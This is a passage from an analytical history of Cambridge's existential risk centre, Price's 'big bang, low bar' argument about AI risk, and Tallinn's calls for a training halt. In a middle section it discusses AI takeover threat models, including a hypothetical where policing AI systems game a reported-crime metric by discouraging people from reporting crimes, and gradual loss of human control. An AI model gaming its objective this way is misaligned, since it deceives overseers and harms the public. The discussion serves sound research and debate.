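Ó hÉigeartaigh defended this breadth in 2019, when readers of the spring report asked what biodiversity had to do with human extinction. One objected that politicians have limited attention for existential risk, and that an influential economist connected with the centre might use it up on a lesser problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh, speaking for himself, doubted that the loss of species was an existential risk on its own, but he denied that the two causes competed. He argued that by doing good work on problems governments already recognised, people who study existential risk, until recently seen as a "flaky" topic,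 would show that they were useful and trustworthy, and would learn how policy gets made. He added that most people in the field thought it too early to press governments hard on transformative AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Tallinn both thought that work on familiar risks could get people to consider strange ones. But Ó hÉigeartaigh also valued the centre's work on subjects other than AI for its own sake. The list of publications fits his account better, because the centre's researchers spent most of their time on such subjects, including climate change and Roman history.

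### The centre in 2026

Since 2023 the centre has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. Both of those centres specialise in AI, and people who worked on AI at CSER have moved towards them. José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of the technical survey, was a CSER researcher in 2018, and the institute now counts him and Ó hÉigeartaigh as members of CFI.

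Ó hÉigeartaigh directs AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme of the two centres. Its researchers study how AI could have extreme or very long-lasting effects, and look for measures that would help in many different futures. CSaP, a Cambridge network for science and policy, reports in its profile *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh* that he also leads projects on AI governance with researchers in China and elsewhere. These projects are a small-scale version of the cooperation that he and Cave recommended in 2018.

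Researchers from the centre also helped to write a 2024 report on AI hardware. It identifies chips and datacentres as perhaps the best targets for policies to reduce AI risk, according to the University of Cambridge's *Aim policies at ‘hardware’ to ensure AI safety, say experts*. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, whereas anybody can copy software.

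The centre has had an unsettled few years. In July 2023 Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University who had taught courses on pandemics and the end of the world, became director. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, a page about a $1 million grant, the institute's support made it possible to fund the post for five years. Connelly left after about eighteen months to become vice dean for AI initiatives at Columbia. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) advertised for a successor to serve for one year at first, and whether the post became permanent would depend on the success of a new master's degree.

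That degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, was due to take its first students in October 2025, and the University of Cambridge is accepting applications for October 2027. Its stated aims are to study and reduce global risk in general, and they do not mention AI. But the current director, S. M. Amadae, studies nuclear war and AI, particularly how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Avin is still at the centre. In 2024 he was seconded to the British government's AI Safety Institute, where, CSER reports, he was to lead a grant programme on protecting society from dangers such as deepfakes and cyberattacks.

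The clearest sign that governments now listen to people from the centre is Ó hÉigeartaigh's role advising the EU. The European Commission records that the sixty independent experts who advise the EU on carrying out its AI Act nominated him as their chair. He serves in a personal capacity, and Cambridge credits the appointment to CFI, but he had spent years running CSER. On 9 October 2026 the experts held a special meeting about recursive self-improvement and incidents in which people had lost control of AI models.

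## How the founders, the centre and outsiders judged it ten years on

### The anniversary panel

In 2021 the centre held an internal panel to mark its tenth anniversary, counting from the taxi ride in Copenhagen. CSER published an account of the panel that December. The listed speakers were Rees, Tallinn, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lalitha Sundaram, one of the centre's first postdoctoral researchers; Price was not among them.

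Tallinn said that in 2011 the study of existential risk had lacked money, talented researchers and a good reputation, and that academics needed all three before they would commit to the subject. He thought its reputation had improved greatly, partly because there was now a centre with both "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in its name. He also thought funding was improving, but that the field still needed more "research muscle".

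Sundaram, a synthetic biologist, first met the term "existential risk" at a series of lunchtime discussions in Cambridge. In her first week at the centre, Wired ran articles about "supermen saving the world" and a list of the top ten risks, which did not match the careful discussions she was hearing. She feared that people would dismiss the field as hype or the centre as a vanity project. By 2021 she found the field much more serious. She said researchers no longer told other scientists that they were the risk, and instead worked with them to reduce it.

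CSER says it tried to combine the founders' three different aims in its mission statement, but the panel still saw tension between policy work and academic research. Advising officials leaves researchers less time to write papers, and the centre had not decided how many of its people should aim to become professors.

The panel examined only biological risk and climate change in depth. Sundaram thought it very unlikely, for now, that a lone terrorist could kill huge numbers of people with a disease, though synthetic biology might change that in ten or twenty years. Rees wanted more research on extreme climate scenarios. The panel discussed AI mainly as a field that had gained attention, funding and new institutes. This focus was reasonable for a centre with a broad remit in the second year of a pandemic.

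Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence of progress was five recent papers in the Nature group's journals, another paper with more than 500 citations, and contributions to policy on AI and climate change. CSER's account does not address whether AI had become safer since 2011. That would have been hard to answer, because nobody can observe a disaster that research has prevented. But money, talent and reputation are only means to safer AI, which was the purpose of the research Price and Tallinn had asked for.

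### How AI safety became a discipline

In a 2023 chapter of a book that Rees co-edited, Burden and colleagues cover the research side of the same decade. They divide the history of AI safety into three eras. In the first, until about 2000, there was only speculation, and they call Rees's early scepticism about it "perfectly reasonable". In the second, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Bostrom at Oxford began to reason more formally about machines that pursue goals. The third began after Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, when the book's publicity and the success of neural networks attracted money and researchers, who could now run experiments on real systems.

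The main text of the chapter does not mention the centre or the 2012 article. The closest it comes is a reference to Avin's role-playing game. This is surprising, since one of the founders co-edited the book. Burden and colleagues probably left them out because they were writing a history of ideas and techniques, while the centre had mostly brought people together and advised governments. Still, their account suggests that AI safety would have become a discipline without the centre.

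The older case for worrying about AI assumed a sudden leap in ability, like Good's intelligence explosion. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first, and the research group AI Impacts found that sudden leaps have been rare in history. Burden and colleagues answer that the danger doesn't depend on a leap. Suppose police forces gradually hand over their work to AI systems trained to reduce reported crime. The systems could score well by discouraging people from reporting it. If companies and governments rely on similar systems, people could lose control bit by bit. This argument supports the 2012 article's conclusion without its weakest step, the jump in ability that was supposed to follow when machines became better programmers than people.

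Another objection is to the claim that most possible goals would lead a powerful machine to seize resources. The researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that engineers don't pick designs at random. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include an open one, yet airlines fly with all of them closed. Burden and colleagues take the point seriously but note that alignment research is proving harder than making AI more capable, and that a powerful system could be fatal even if only slightly misaligned. The most complete assessment they knew of put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%.

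By 2023, the research Price and Tallinn had asked for existed. One proposal was to have two AI models argue opposite sides of a question, so that a person could judge an answer too hard to check directly. But there was still no satisfactory way to make advanced AI safe, and only hundreds of people were working on the problem.

### Price's dispute with *Nature*

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that such talk drew attention away from real harms. They added that it suited technology companies, because the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

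Price and Connelly replied in *Nature and the Machines* in July 2023, the month Connelly became the centre's director. *Nature* printed a letter from them in October, and Price alone published a longer version of the argument that month.

They thought it absurd to assume that people can worry about only one thing at a time. Near and distant risks are also connected. If addictive apps damage people's mental health, for example, society will cope less well with every other threat.

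Their main argument generalised the example of the suspicious package. As Price puts it, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for this principle as handy as "correlation is not causation", and proposed "big bang, low bar".

Price states the principle in words, but it is easy to write as a comparison of costs. Looking into a risk is worthwhile when

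p × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of looking. The bar that p has to clear is C divided by L, so it falls as the possible loss grows. Suppose it costs £10,000 to send a robot to a suspicious package and a bomb would do £100 million of damage. The police should then send the robot whenever the chance of a bomb is above 1 in 10,000. If the bomb could do a hundred times more damage, a chance of one in a million would be enough.

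The principle also affects who bears the burden of proof. Hospitals test many healthy people with chest pain, because missing a heart attack is worse than wasting a test. Criminal courts do the opposite, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. With AI, wrongly dismissing the danger could mean losing everything, so Price puts the heavier burden on those who want to dismiss it. He claimed only that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure, not that he knew they were wrong.

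He cites the space shuttle Challenger as a warning. It exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had said it was too cold to launch. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the real figure at about 1 in 100.

Price suggested holding AI to a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If three of those yearly flights end in a serious accident, the rate is about one in 12 million, which he rounded to one in 10 million. He called this a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. The 5% estimate that Burden and colleagues cite is half a million times higher.

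The airline figure is a risk per flight, and Price does not say what would count as a flight for AI. It could be one model, a year of development or the whole transition to machines more capable than people. If it is a year, the limit allows a total risk of about 1 in 100,000 over a century. Airlines also know their accident rate because they fly so often, but nobody could measure the rate at which AI wipes out humanity. The figure illustrates well how low the acceptable risk should be, but nobody could use it as a safety test.

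### How much the principle justifies

The simple comparison also assumes that investigating a risk removes it. The police robot more or less does that, but research may achieve little. If research would remove only a fraction r of the danger, the condition becomes p × L × r > C.

Even so, the case for some research is very strong. If we count only the eight billion people alive now and value each life at a modest $1 million, the loss from extinction is $8,000 trillion. A $10 million research programme that removed a thousandth of the risk would be worth its cost if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 800,000. Almost nobody who has tried to estimate the risk from AI puts it that low. The 2012 article asked only for serious research, so the last step of its argument holds.

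But the principle does not determine how much to spend. The first $10 million probably does more good than the hundredth, and at some point the money would do more good elsewhere. *Nature*'s complaint was partly about this. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and proposes that people work on near and distant risks together. This avoids wasteful specialisation but doesn't settle how to divide a budget. The editors' objection also depends on the claim that talk of doomsday takes attention away from present harms, and Price offers no evidence on whether it does.

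The principle does not put AI ahead of other dangers either. At the anniversary panel, Rees used similar reasoning about the climate, saying an extreme scenario might be less than 5% likely but twenty times worse. At exactly 5%, it would add as much expected harm as a certain outcome of ordinary severity (0.05 × 20 = 1). The principle can apply even to physics experiments. *Extinction of the human species*, Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of what could kill everyone, mentions estimates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million for the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. The highest is a hundred times Price's aviation limit. Ranking the risks requires estimates of how likely they are, and Price and Tallinn had said in 2012 that nobody could estimate this for AI with much confidence.

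### AI beside the other risks

Ó hÉigeartaigh's review collects existing estimates of extinction risk. The chance that a natural hazard will wipe us out is below 1 in 870,000 a year, judging by how long humans and their close ancestors have survived. Climate change and nuclear war could kill vast numbers of people, but he thinks neither is likely to kill everyone directly. For AI he lists three routes to a global catastrophe: its use in war, faster development of other dangerous technologies, and loss of control over a machine of superhuman ability. He links the last most directly to extinction and, much like the article's fourth step, says it could happen because the machine was indifferent to human survival.

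The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and a one in ten chance of one caused by AI. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad.

These figures put AI at or near the top of the list, but they are mostly guesswork. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that we "must fumble in the dark with what we have", because no similar species has gone extinct in a way we could learn from. The survey is good evidence that worry about AI is no longer eccentric, but much weaker evidence about the size of the danger, since AI researchers have no past cases to learn from either.

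Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that a civilisation that deals well with war, disease and environmental damage will be better placed to handle whatever comes next. He does not conclude that AI should get most of the money, which fits his earlier defence of the centre's work on other subjects.

Some of the sharpest criticism of the field came from people close to it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then a researcher at the centre, published a critique in 2021. One of two objections that Ó hÉigeartaigh reports from a later version is that Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the loss of humanity's "desirable future potential", but his idea of a desirable future owes a lot to transhumanism, the hope of using technology to transcend human limits, and most people may not want that future. This objection hardly affects the 2012 article, whose argument assumes only that people want to survive.

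The more serious objection is that high enough stakes could seem to justify a pre-emptive war or an authoritarian government. The low-bar principle has the same weakness, because an enormous possible loss makes almost any measure to prevent it look acceptable. Price applies the principle only to taking a risk seriously, which demands little. Anyone who uses it to defend drastic action also has to count the harm the action would do, including the chance that it would make a catastrophe more likely.

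### Tallinn's investments and his call for a halt

Tallinn now wants much more than research. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under human control. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he wants a halt to training, though people could keep using existing models. He said that no government had understood what was about to happen, but he saw the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

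Tallinn has also helped to pay for the technology he fears. He was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board, and in 2021, the year of the anniversary panel, he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. In 2023 he told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that this was also "proliferation" and he was not sure anyone should be doing such work. Anthropic went public in November 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) valued the company at about $1.1 trillion in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. Forbes estimates Tallinn's fortune at more than $20 billion, roughly 100,000 times what he gave to start the centre.

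This makes him an obvious target for *Nature*'s suspicion about motives, which other critics share. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. That history is doubtful, because Good raised the problem of control in 1965 and Tallinn was warning about AI ten years before Anthropic existed. Companies may still find the story useful. Hype is a poor explanation for Tallinn's demand for a halt, since a halt would probably hurt a company whose value depends on better models. But a halt that left existing models in use would protect the companies that are already ahead.

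The low-bar principle does not support a halt as easily as it supported a research centre. Stopping all training would mean losing or delaying the benefits of the next models, perhaps including new medicines, so the case for a halt depends much more on how likely disaster is. Tallinn thinks it is very likely, but most of the estimates above are far lower than his.

A halt or a limit also needs a definition. Dina says that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it skills such as coding. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, objected that limiting this measure alone would push companies to do more of the later training, which he thinks may be riskier.
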